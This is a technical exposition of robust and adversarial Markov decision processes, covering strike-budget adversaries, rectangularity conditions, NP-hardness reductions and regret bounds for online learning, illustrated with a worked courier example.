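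Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit how many times the adversary can depart from the nominal model. Each departure is a strike. They justify the limit with a probability bound. If departures in different states are independent and their probabilities add up to $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their number is at most

$$m+\tfrac13\log\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18m}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

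For 100 states that each depart with probability 0.05, $m=5$, and the bound for $\delta=0.05$ is 11.6. The planner can then allow for 11 strikes instead of 100, or 9 by an exact binomial calculation. The argument assumes that states depart independently, so it fails if one storm can hit many states at once. Against a real opponent, the limit must be based on what is known about the opponent's resources.

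### The remaining budget as part of the state

Suppose the adversary can strike at most $k$ times. It chooses each strike after seeing the planner's action, and the planner learns of each strike once it has happened. A policy that depends only on the current state $s$ is not good enough, because the planner should be more careful when the adversary has three strikes left than when it has none. The past limits the adversary's future choices only through the number of strikes already used, so the planner needs to know only the pair $(s,d)$, where $d$ is the number of strikes left.

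Let $V_d(s)$ be the lowest worst-case cost from state $s$ with $d$ strikes left. With no strikes left, $V_0$ solves the ordinary Bellman equation for the nominal model $\hat P$. For $d\ge1$ the adversary compares saving a strike with using it:

$$V_d(s)=\min_a\max\Big\{c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)V_d(s'),\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V_{d-1}(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

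The planner finds $V_0$ first, then $V_1$, and so on. When it solves for $V_d$, the second term is already known, and only the first contains $V_d$. If a strike can also change the cost, the inner maximum is taken over the cost as well.

On the pairs $(s,d)$, the adversary's set is again sa-rectangular, so value iteration converges and some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on $(s,d)$. Grand-Clément describes the new problem as $k+1$ copies of the MDP. Each strike moves the process to the next copy, and in the last copy the adversary can do nothing. For a problem with $T$ steps, $n$ states and $m$ actions, the backward induction of Mannor and colleagues takes time of order $Tknm(n+M)$, where $M$ is the time needed to find the worst strike for one state.

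An extra strike cannot hurt the adversary, so $V_d$ never decreases as $d$ grows, and it never exceeds the solution $V^*$ of the robust Bellman equation. It also approaches $V^*$ quickly. The adversary always has the option of striking at once, so $V_d\ge TV_{d-1}$, where $T$ is the robust Bellman operator. Since $T$ is a contraction,

$$\|V^*-V_d\|\le\gamma\,\|V^*-V_{d-1}\|\le\gamma^d\,\|V^*-V_0\|.$$

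With $\gamma=0.9$, an adversary limited to 22 strikes can cause at least nine tenths of the increase over the nominal cost that an adversary with unlimited strikes can cause. Counting strikes is therefore worthwhile only when the budget is small compared with the number of steps that matter after discounting.

### The courier against $k$ strikes

An attempt still costs 2 by the north route and 3 by the south route, and fails with probability 0.1 on either. A strike raises that probability to 0.5 on the north route or 0.2 on the south route, for one attempt only. With $k\ge1$ strikes left, the cost at the depot satisfies

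$$V_k=\min\big\{2+\max(0.1V_k,\,0.5V_{k-1}),\ \ 3+\max(0.1V_k,\,0.2V_{k-1})\big\}.$$

The second term in each maximum is larger, so the adversary strikes at every opportunity. If it waited, the parcel would probably arrive before the adversary had another chance. Since $V_0=2/0.9=2.22$, we get $V_1=2+0.5\times2.22=3.11$. The table gives the worst-case cost of each first choice when all later choices are optimal.

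| Strikes left | North first | South first | Best first route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.22 | 3.22 | North |
| 1 | 3.11 | 3.44 | North |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.62 | North |
| 3 | 3.78 | 3.71 | South |
| 4 | 3.86 | 3.74 | South |
| Unlimited | 3.88 | 3.75 | South |

Going north saves 1 now, but under attack its probability of returning the courier to the depot is 0.3 higher. South is therefore better once the cost of being back at the depot exceeds $1/0.3=3.33$. With two strikes left, that cost is 3.11 after a strike, so north is still better. With three left, it is 3.56, so south is better. From then on, each extra strike closes four fifths of the remaining gap between the cost from the depot and 3.75.

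When the adversary has three strikes left, the courier should go south. If a strike makes that attempt fail, two strikes remain and the courier should switch to the north route. If the attempt fails without a strike, the courier should go south again.

Overestimating the adversary's budget can also raise the courier's cost. A courier who plans for unlimited strikes always goes south. If the adversary has only one strike, this policy has a worst-case cost of 3.67 instead of 3.11, and if it has none, the cost is 3.33 instead of 2.22. Underestimating the budget does less harm here. Always going north costs at most 3.78 against three strikes, only 0.07 more than the best policy.

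### Strikes of different sizes

A limit on the number of strikes suits an adversary that either strikes or doesn't. If small departures from the nominal values are common and large ones rare, the planner can limit their total size instead. For Mannor and colleagues, a strike that goes halfway from the nominal values to the edge of the uncertainty set counts as half a unit of the budget. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly limits the sum of the distances between the nominal and the perturbed distributions. The state then includes the remaining budget, which is a real number, so the planner usually has to round it to a grid and accept an approximate solution.

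In a process that never ends, any fixed number of strikes eventually runs out. To avoid this, Mannor and colleagues also discount the strikes, so that a strike at time $t$ uses only $\beta^t$ units of the budget. If the adversary has budget $d$ and uses $b$ now, it has $(d-b)/\beta$ at the next step, measured in that step's units. Unused budget therefore grows, and an adversary with any left can always strike again if it waits long enough.

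### When the planner cannot see the strikes

The recursion assumes that the planner knows $d$. Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which this is reasonable. In one, an outside signal accompanies the strike, such as a storm that a helicopter pilot can see. In the other, the outcome reveals the strike because it would happen very rarely in the nominal model.

Their simulation is of the second kind. A shop with room for 20 items orders stock every day for 100 days and expects ten customers a day, but on random days 20 arrive at once. Policies that planned for roughly the expected number of rushes earned about as much as the best policy for a planner who knew how likely a rush was. Policies that planned for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse. Because the rushes came at random, the simulation tests whether a budget avoids needless caution, but not how well the policy performs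 against an adversary who chooses when to cause them.

A courier who fails to get through may not know whether a strike caused the failure. In the example, this does not raise the worst-case cost, because the courier can count attempts instead of strikes. Against three strikes, going south on the first attempt and north on all later ones keeps the worst-case cost at 3.71. The adversary could make the count misleading by holding a strike back, but the current attempt is then more likely to succeed, and the adversary loses more than it gains.

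In other problems, seeing the strikes does help. Suppose the courier must cross a bridge, which costs 2, and then choose between a ferry, which costs 2, and a road, which costs 5. The adversary can strike once, raising the cost of the bridge to 6 or the cost of the ferry to 12. A courier who can see whether the bridge was struck takes the ferry if it was and the road if it wasn't, for a total cost of at most 8. If the courier cannot see this, the lowest achievable worst-case expected cost is 9.8, which comes from taking the ferry with probability 0.4 and the road otherwise.

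The problem becomes much harder if the adversary must place its strikes in advance. In the second model of Mannor and colleagues, it chooses at most $k$ states before the process starts, and its changes there apply on every visit. A single strike at the depot then raises the courier's cost to 3.75, as much as an unlimited number of temporary ones. Adding the budget to the state no longer helps, because the adversary uses it all before the first step and the planner doesn't know where. Mannor and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given worst-case cost is achievable is NP-hard, even if the adversary can only move each state's parameters along a line segment. Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether a given number of vertices can touch every edge of a graph. If strikes change only costs, the problem is again linear in visit frequencies, like the one-shot games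 with an extra-cost budget, and can be solved in polynomial time.

### Remembering more than a count

For some links between interventions, the planner needs a different kind of memory. Suppose the adversary can disrupt roads in the northern half of the city or in the southern half, but not both. Once the courier has seen a disruption in the north, the south is safe. The planner has to remember which of three situations holds: no disruption so far, disruption in the north, or disruption in the south.

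Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised their model in this direction in 2016. For any group of states still to come, they consider the set of transition probabilities that the adversary can still choose for those states, given its choices elsewhere. An uncertainty set is $k$-rectangular if, for every such group, the adversary's possible earlier choices lead to at most $k$ different sets. Here $k$ is the number of possibilities the planner may have to keep track of, not the number of strikes. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because the adversary's earlier choices never restrict its later ones. A limit of $K$ strikes gives $k=K+1$, and the divided city gives $k=3$. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) likewise presents the lightning model as a special case.

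The planner adds a label for the current set of remaining options to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most $k$, and then works backwards as before. This method requires a finite number of steps and a process that visits each state at most once. Grand-Clément stresses that the planner must also see the transition probabilities the adversary chose, not only the resulting state. The number $k$ can be large. If the adversary commits to one of $l$ rectangular sets without announcing which, the planner has to track which sets still fit what it has seen, and there can be up to $2^l-1$ combinations.

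### Transition probabilities built from shared factors

Interventions can also be linked because different actions depend on the same underlying conditions. Suppose traffic control sends couriers on the north route over a bridge 80% of the time and through a tunnel 20% of the time, while on the south route the proportions are 30% and 70%. An adversary who blocks the bridge then affects both routes, though not equally. In general, a factor model has the form

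$$P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^r u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s'),$$

where the weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, non-negative and add up to 1, and each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) shows that if the factors may restrict one another, models of this form can represent any uncertainty set, so they are intractable in general. The set is called r-rectangular if the adversary chooses each $w_i$ from its own set $\mathcal W_i$, independently of the other factors.

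Such a set usually links different states, but the ordinary robust Bellman equation still solves the problem if the costs do not depend on the next state. For given values $v$, the adversary's problem at a state-action pair is

$$\max_{w_1,\dots,w_r}\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\sum_{s'}w_i(s')v(s')=\sum_iu_{sa}(i)\max_{w_i\in\mathcal W_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')v(s').$$

The adversary's best $w_i$ on the right is the same for every state and action, so a single choice of factors gives the worst case everywhere. If the sets $\mathcal W_i$ are closed, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, and its worst-case cost over the factor set is the same as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. A factor model can describe the uncertainty more faithfully, but the links between transitions do not make the plan less pessimistic. Grand-Clément remarks that it may be easier to work with the rectangular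 set directly.

If costs depend on the next state, the adversary maximises the average of $c(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$, and the best factor for one state may be a poor choice for another. This happened in the earlier example with bets on whether the state would change. The set there had a single factor, and a policy that learned from the past beat every stationary one. Replacing the costs with their averages does not solve the problem, because the averages depend on the factors that the adversary chooses.

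Under the same condition on costs, the method also covers some larger classes. The adversary may choose the weights as well as the factors, provided it chooses the weights for each state-action pair independently. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also combines s-rectangular uncertainty in some states with shared factors in the rest, which gives a strictly larger class than either kind alone.

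### Why linked interventions are hard in general

Budgets and factors are exceptions. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets. The proof, adapted from work by Goh and colleagues, uses a process in which the planner has no decisions to make.

The process is a walk on a directed graph with $n$ vertices, and each visit to the starting vertex has a cost of $-1$, which is a payment of 1 to the planner. The adversary chooses the probability of following each edge and wants these visits to be rare. The probabilities on the edges leaving each vertex must sum to 1, as usual, but so must those on the edges entering it. This second condition links the adversary's choices at different states, though the set of allowed transition probabilities is still a convex polytope.

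If $\tau$ is the number of steps before the walk returns to its start, the expected discounted payment is $1/(1-\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau])$. The condition on incoming edges implies that $\tau$ is at most $n$ on average. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$, it follows that $\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^{n}$, so the payment is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

The adversary can reach this bound only if the walk always returns after exactly $n$ steps. This is possible if and only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every vertex once. Randomising does not remove this requirement, because any permitted choice is an average of choices that send each vertex to a single successor, and each of these would have to contain such a cycle. An efficient method for finding the worst case would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.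 Without the condition on incoming edges, the set would be rectangular and the adversary could find the worst case by solving an MDP.

Changing costs and transitions together can be just as hard without any link between states. Suppose the process makes one move, from a start state to a vertex of an undirected graph. The adversary picks the probability $x_j$ of arriving at each vertex $j$, and arriving there costs the total probability of $j$'s neighbours. With $A_{ij}=1$ for neighbours and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is $\sum_{i,j}x_iA_{ij}x_j$. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus gives its maximum as

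$$1-\frac1\omega,$$

where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all neighbours of one another. For a triangle, the adversary gives each vertex probability 1/3 and the cost is 2/3. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so finding the worst case is too, even though the set is a convex polytope and only one state is uncertain.

The same sum shows why factor models need the condition on costs. Suppose one unknown distribution $x$ determines every next vertex, and the planner incurs a cost of 1 whenever two successive vertices are neighbours. The expected cost for each pair of successive vertices is $\sum_{i,j}x_iA_{ij}x_j$, so finding the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément found both clique proofs with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

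Planning can still be hard when costs don't depend on the next state. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who picks a cost vector from a finite list and transitions from a finite sa-rectangular set. The problem is easy if the adversary picks only the costs, by linear programming, or only the transitions, by the robust Bellman equation. They prove that when the adversary picks both, finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy can be NP-hard. The cost vectors link the states, which rules out the robust Bellman equation, and the adversary's choice of transitions rules out the linear program over visit frequencies.

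### Two possible models are enough

When the adversary chooses from a short list of complete transition models, the planner can easily evaluate a policy by computing its cost under each model, but finding the best policy can still be hard. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this for two models by a reduction from the set partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

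Suppose the planner passes a row of junctions, and junction $t$ can cause a delay of $w_t$. In one model going left causes the delay at every junction, and in the other going right does. In the first model, a deterministic policy's cost is the sum of the delays at the junctions where it goes left, and in the second it is the sum at the junctions where it goes right. Its worst-case cost is half the total delay only if these two sums are equal. With delays of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the planner can go left at the first and last junctions and right at the others, for a cost of 4 in either model.

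Tossing a coin at every junction would keep the worst-case cost to half the total without any calculation. Li therefore adds a second choice of direction after each delay, and choosing the direction that caused the delay costs 1 more. A memoryless planner that tossed a coin does not know which direction to avoid. Only a policy that never randomises between the two directions can now keep the worst-case cost to half the total, so finding the best randomised policy is also NP-hard.

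The proof applies to policies that ignore the past. A planner with memory would know the model after the first junction and could avoid every later delay. Li does not consider policies with memory because the memory they need can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

These results also undermine a popular method, projected subgradient descent. It finds the worst model for the current policy, changes the action probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers the cost under that model, and repeats. It does not require rectangularity, and several papers, including an earlier one by Kitamura, claimed that it always comes close to the optimum. Li gives a counterexample with two models, and so do Kitamura and colleagues. In the latter, which has three states and two actions, always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change makes it worse. Always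 taking the first action costs only 0.1, but the method never reaches that policy if it starts at the wrong one and takes small steps.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that the method does work if every policy has a unique worst transition model, or if the worst case can be computed separately for each action, as in sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. The first condition helps little with a finite list of models, because Li shows that under this condition the same model must be the worst for every policy, so the planner could discard the others and solve an ordinary MDP. Whether the guarantee holds for all s-rectangular sets is still open.

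Other work narrows the set or changes the goal. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies linked transition sets defined by an $L_p$ norm, because the general problem is strongly NP-hard whether or not the sets are convex. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers the goal of limiting how far a policy's cost can exceed that of the best policy for the true model. This goal is less pessimistic because it excludes costs that no policy could have avoided. But both policies' costs depend on the same transitions, which links the states even if the uncertainty set does not. Finding the best policy is then at least as hard as comparing sums and differences of square roots, even for sa-rectangular sets. For general polytopes, it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for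 all real numbers.

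## Planning over many episodes while costs and transitions keep changing

Suppose the courier makes the same delivery every day, and each night the adversary decides where to put the sensor. Tossing a coin every morning still guarantees an average cost of 4.5. But if the adversary puts the sensor on the north route on 80 of the first 100 days, always going south would have cost an average of $0.8\times3+0.2\times7=3.8$ a day. A courier who remembers past costs could notice the pattern and go south more often.

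Each run of the process from start to goal is an episode. In episode $t$ the planner follows a policy with visit frequencies $f_t$, and the adversary chooses a cost vector $c_t$. After $T$ episodes the planner's regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t\cdot c_t-\min_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f\cdot c_t,$$

its total expected cost minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. The coin-tossing courier has a regret of $450-380=70$ after the 100 days. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the planner's average cost approaches that of the best fixed policy or falls below it.

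The worst case is too easy a benchmark for a planner who can learn. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. Equilibrium play breaks even on average, although always playing paper would win half the games and tie the rest. Low regret also implies the worst-case guarantee. The courier's coin toss is a fixed policy that costs 4.5 a day, so the best fixed policy costs no more, and the courier's average cost is at most $4.5+\mathrm{Reg}_T/T$.

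The best route on each day would be too hard a benchmark. If the adversary places the sensor by tossing a fair coin every night, going north costs 4 on average and going south costs 5, so no courier can expect to average less than 4 a day. Someone who knew the sensor's position each morning would average 2.5, and learning cannot reduce this gap of 1.5 a day.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour began the study of this problem in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Their process never restarts, its transitions are fixed and known, and the planner sees the whole cost function after each step. Their method keeps weights on the actions in every state and lowers an action's weight when its total future cost under the current policy is high. Its regret after $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt T$, provided the effects of the past fade quickly enough. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) restates this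 condition using a constant $\tau$ that limits how long the effects of the starting state last under any policy. Without such a condition, a bad early choice could leave the planner in a costly part of the process for a long time. Episodes remove this difficulty because each one starts afresh.

### Mirror descent over visit frequencies

Zimin and Neu (2013) solved the episodic problem by working with visit frequencies. Each episode has $H$ steps, and each state belongs to one step, so the planner visits it at most once per episode. There are $n$ states with $m$ actions in each, and all costs lie between 0 and 1. The frequency $f(s,a)$ is the probability of visiting $s$ and taking $a$ there during an episode. The frequencies that satisfy flow conservation form a convex set $\mathcal F$, which stays the same in every episode as long as the transitions do. In each episode, the planner therefore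 picks a point of $\mathcal F$ and only afterwards sees the costs, which are linear in $f$.

Always playing the policy with the lowest total cost so far works badly against an adversary who knows the rule. The adversary can work out which route the courier will take each day and put the sensor there, so the courier incurs a cost of at least 6 a day, while the best fixed policy incurs at most 4.5. The planner has to randomise and shift its probabilities gradually, as mirror descent does.

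1. Start with the member $f_1$ of $\mathcal F$ that has the highest entropy, $-\sum_{s,a}f(s,a)\log f(s,a)$. This spreads the visits as evenly as flow conservation allows.
2. In episode $t$, follow the policy recovered from $f_t$ and then observe $c_t$.
3. Reduce the frequency of each action according to its cost: $\tilde f_{t+1}(s,a)=f_t(s,a)\,e^{-\eta c_t(s,a)}$. The learning rate $\eta>0$ sets how strongly the planner reacts.
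4. The result usually violates flow conservation, so project it back. Let $f_{t+1}$ be the member of $\mathcal F$ that minimises the relative entropy
$$D(f\,\|\,\tilde f_{t+1})=\sum_{s,a}\Big[f(s,a)\log\frac{f(s,a)}{\tilde f_{t+1}(s,a)}-f(s,a)+\tilde f_{t+1}(s,a)\Big].$$

The last two steps together minimise $\eta f\cdot c_t+D(f\,\|\,f_t)$ over $\mathcal F$. The first term favours policies that would have had a low cost in the latest episode, and the second penalises large changes from $f_t$.

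The projection has a simple form. Introducing a multiplier $w(s)$ for each flow equation, with $w(\text{goal})=0$, gives

$$f_{t+1}(s,a)=f_t(s,a)\exp\Big(-\eta\Big[c_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)w(s')-w(s)\Big]\Big).$$

The bracketed expression has the same form as the slack in the linear program over values, so the update shifts frequency away from actions with a large slack. To find $w$, the planner minimises $\sum_{s,a}f_{t+1}(s,a)-\eta w(s_0)$, with $f_{t+1}$ written as above. This convex problem has one variable per state and no constraints.

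The courier's problem has only one state, and the projection just rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. Take $\eta=0.2$ and start with $f_N=f_S=0.5$. On the first day the sensor is on the north route, so the costs are 6 and 3. Step 3 gives $0.5e^{-1.2}=0.151$ and $0.5e^{-0.6}=0.274$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.425, gives $f_N=0.354$ and $f_S=0.646$.

On the second day the adversary moves the sensor to the south route, and the costs are 2 and 7. The frequencies become $0.354e^{-0.4}=0.238$ and $0.646e^{-1.4}=0.159$, or 0.599 and 0.401 after rescaling. The courier's expected costs for the two days are 4.50 and 5.23, a total of 9.73. Always going north would have cost 8, so the regret is 1.73. With $\eta=0.1$ the courier would have moved less towards the south route after the first day, and the regret would have been 1.37. But a smaller $\eta$ increases the regret if the sensor stays where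 it is.

### Why regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes

The proof uses $D(f\,\|\,f_t)$ to measure how far the planner is from any fixed competitor $f$ in $\mathcal F$. Substituting the definition of $\tilde f_{t+1}$ gives

$$\eta\,c_t\cdot(f_t-f)=D(f\,\|\,f_t)-D(f\,\|\,\tilde f_{t+1})+D(f_t\,\|\,\tilde f_{t+1}).$$

Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a member of that set, so $D(f\,\|\,f_{t+1})\le D(f\,\|\,\tilde f_{t+1})$. When we add up the equation over all episodes, the distances to $f$ therefore cancel, apart from the first one:

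$$\eta\,\mathrm{Reg}_T\le D(f\,\|\,f_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(f_t\,\|\,\tilde f_{t+1}),$$

where $f$ is now the best fixed policy in hindsight. Because $f_1$ has the highest entropy, the first term is at most $H\log(nm/H)$. Each term in the sum equals $\sum_{s,a}f_t(e^{-\eta c_t}-1+\eta c_t)$. This is at most $\tfrac12\eta^2\sum_{s,a}f_tc_t^2$, and so at most $\tfrac12\eta^2H$, since the frequencies add up to $H$. Hence

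$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le\frac{H\log(nm/H)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta HT}{2},$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ makes the right-hand side $H\sqrt{2T\log(nm/H)}$.

The courier's costs range from 2 to 7, so the bound is $5\sqrt{2T\log2}$, or about $5.9\sqrt T$. This is at most 0.59 a day after 100 days and 0.06 a day after 10,000. The best learning rate for 100 days is about 0.024, much lower than the 0.2 in the example.

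The same proof applies if the planner treats each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies as a separate option and keeps a weight for each. The bound is then $H\sqrt{2Tn\log m}$. Using visit frequencies instead requires only $nm$ numbers and gives a better bound.

### Seeing only the incurred costs

The update requires the cost of every action, including those the planner did not take. A planner who sees only the costs it incurs can replace $c_t$ with an estimate

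$$\hat c_t(s,a)=\frac{c_t(s,a)}{f_t(s,a)}\ \text{ if the planner took } a \text{ in } s,\qquad \hat c_t(s,a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Since the planner takes $a$ in $s$ with probability $f_t(s,a)$, the estimate is correct on average. Suppose the sensor is on the north route on the first day and the courier tosses a coin to choose a route. Going north gives estimates of 12 for the north route and 0 for the south, and going south gives 0 and 6. The estimates average 6 and 3, which are the true costs.

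Individual estimates can be misleading, however. If the courier goes south, the cheaper route that day, the estimate makes south look expensive, and with $\eta=0.2$ the courier goes north the next day with probability 0.77. (A courier who knew the table of costs could work out the sensor's position from either cost, but many planners have no such table.) To limit the effect of this noise, the planner must use a smaller learning rate. In the proof, the average of $\sum f_t\hat c_t^2$ is $\sum c_t^2$, which can be as large as $nm$ instead of $H$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{2HnmT\log(nm/H)}$. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, credit Zimin and Neu with this rate and note that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

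### Learning fixed transitions at the same time

If the transitions are fixed but unknown, the planner has to estimate $\mathcal F$. It usually keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability and optimises over all visit frequencies consistent with those ranges. As when an adversary evaluated a fixed policy, the constraints stay linear if the variables are the expected numbers of moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) obtained regret of order $Hn\sqrt{mT}$ in this way when the planner sees all costs, and Jin and colleagues (2020) matched this when it sees only the costs it incurs.

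The known lower bound was $H\sqrt{nmT}$, which applies even if the planner sees all costs. Until November 2026, the best upper bound was larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$. That month, Kulkarni and colleagues reached $H^{5/2}\sqrt{nmT}$, which is an improvement only when $n$ is greater than $H^3$. Later the same month, Li and Tsuchiya matched the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, with a method that uses only the costs the planner incurs.

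Their method removes two sources of the extra $\sqrt n$. Earlier proofs bounded the effect of wrong transition estimates by the width of the plausible range. Li and Tsuchiya instead measure the effect in each episode by comparing the value of the state the planner reached with the average value under the estimated transitions. They then add the difference to the costs in the update.

The second problem is that $\hat c_t$ requires dividing by a visit probability $q$ that depends on the unknown transitions. Apart from a scaling factor, Li and Tsuchiya charge an observed cost $c$ in instalments over later episodes, and each instalment is smaller than the last by a fraction $q$ on average. The total is

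$$c+(1-q)c+(1-q)^2c+\cdots=\frac cq,$$

so the planner never has to divide by $q$. It estimates each reduction from whether the later episode visits the same state and action, and corrects for any change of policy in between.

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The example has $H=10$ steps, $n=50$ states, $m=2$ actions and $T=10{,}000$ episodes, so no planner's regret can exceed $HT=100{,}000$.

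| Transitions | Costs the planner sees | Order of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | All | $H\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Fixed and known | Incurred only | $\sqrt{HnmT}$ | 3,200 |
| Fixed but unknown | Incurred only, 2020 bound | $Hn\sqrt{mT}$ | 71,000 |
| Fixed but unknown | Incurred only, 2026 bound | $H\sqrt{nmT}$ | 10,000 |

The last figure makes the new method look better than it should because it leaves out the bound's second term, $H^2n^3m^2\max(nm,H^2)$ times a logarithm. In the example, this term is about five billion even without the logarithm, so the bound is uninformative until there are at least half a billion episodes. Li and Tsuchiya settle how regret grows in the long run, but their theorem gives no useful guarantee for a planner with 10,000 episodes.

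### What goes wrong when transitions change

All these methods compare the planner with one fixed point of $\mathcal F$. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) explains why this fails when the adversary can change the transitions between episodes. The best policy in hindsight is still fixed, but its visit frequencies and the set $\mathcal F$ change from one episode to the next, so the distances in the proof no longer cancel.

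Keeping a weight for every deterministic policy still works if the planner sees the transitions and costs after each episode. It can then calculate what each policy would have cost, and the proof does not depend on how those costs arose. The regret is at most $H\sqrt{2Tn\log m}$, as before. The number of policies makes this method inefficient, and there is good evidence that no efficient alternative exists.

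*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) shows this with a shortest-path problem. In the courier's version, two parallel streets have $k$ crossings between them. Each morning the courier starts on the first street and learns which crossings are open. At each open crossing, the courier may change streets or stay. One of the two streets has a cost of 1 at its end, and the courier learns which one only after the trip.

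One fixed policy is to change streets at every open crossing in some set $J$. It finishes on the second street exactly when the number of open crossings in $J$ is odd. An adversary could open crossings at random and put the cost on the street where this policy does not finish, except on a random 10% of days, when it puts the cost on the street where the policy does finish. The policy then costs 0.1 a day on average, while a courier who doesn't know $J$ can only guess, at an average cost of 0.5 a day. Working out $J$ from past days is learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers use because it seems to be hard. The fastest algorithm that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite takes time $2^{O(k/\log k)}$.

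They prove that a planner with running time polynomial in $k$ and $T$ and regret at most $\mathrm{poly}(k)\,T^{1-\delta}$, for some $\delta>0$, would give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning parities. This result replaced a hardness claim that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour announced in 2004 but withdrew after finding an error. In an earlier version of the paper, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) point out that the old proof assumed that the planner chooses a deterministic policy for all states before seeing the current state.

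### When the planner cannot see the transitions

With less information, unlimited computing power doesn't help either. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that a planner who sees only its own states and payoffs can have regret of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^HT},\,T\},$$

whatever method it uses. For episodes of 40 steps, the regret can grow in proportion to $T$ for about a trillion episodes.

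The example works like a combination lock. The planner makes $H$ binary choices, and only one combination earns the reward at the end. Each step has two possible states, one on the right track and one on the wrong track. The adversary randomly decides anew in each episode which state is which, so the planner sees a random sequence of states whether its choices are right or wrong. It learns only whether the whole combination succeeded, and there are $2^H$ combinations to try. The best fixed policy has the secret combination built in and can correct for the random labels, because the right action can be read from each state's label. A planner that saw the transition probabilities after each episode could work out the combination quickly.

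Liu and colleagues show that a planner can still have large regret when it also sees the actions of an opponent that influences the transitions. Regret can be of order $\min\{T,2^H\}/H$ even if the opponent picks at random from $H$ policies that depend only on the current state. The planner sees what the opponent did in the states they reached, but not which of the $H$ policies the opponent was following, so it faces a problem with a hidden state.

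If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, Liu and colleagues achieve regret of order $H^2n\sqrt{mT}$ against the best policy that depends only on the current state and time, where $m$ is now the number of action pairs. The computation remains hard even if the planner knows the game and the opponent chooses at random from a small, known set of policies. If the benchmark also includes policies that remember earlier steps of the episode, the exponential lower bound applies again.

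The bounds of Tian and Liu for planners with limited information rest on no unproven assumptions, so a faster algorithm cannot overturn them. Schlisselberg and colleagues slightly strengthened Tian's bound and gave a matching upper bound. The result of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, so a fast algorithm for that problem would undermine it. Cryptographers were still relying on this assumption in September 2026, when Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) called it foundational in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*. In the same month, *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gave a new algorithm for a related task, but it only matches the running times that search algorithms reached in 2003 and 2005. As of December 2026, there was no sign of a polynomial-time algorithm, so the computational bound probably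 still stood.

### Limits that make changing transitions manageable

The parity example requires an adversary that controls both the costs and the map. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give efficient methods for more restricted adversaries. If the adversary chooses the map but the costs come from a fixed distribution, the planner can estimate each road's average cost, and its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ even against the best path on each day's map. If the adversary chooses both but uses only $G$ different maps, the regret is of order $G\sqrt T$. The hardness proof uses a number of maps proportional to $T$.

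They also treat a process that never restarts. If the process forgets its past quickly under every policy and every transition model the adversary may use, a planner who compares itself with $N$ policies has an expected regret of at most

$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log N}+\log N$$

after $T$ steps, where $\tau$ measures how long the process takes to forget. With a million policies, $\tau=2$ and a million steps, this is about 0.045 per step. The method changes policy with probability at most $\sqrt{\log N/T}$ at each step, so the process has usually settled down before the next change. It still has to keep a weight for each policy.

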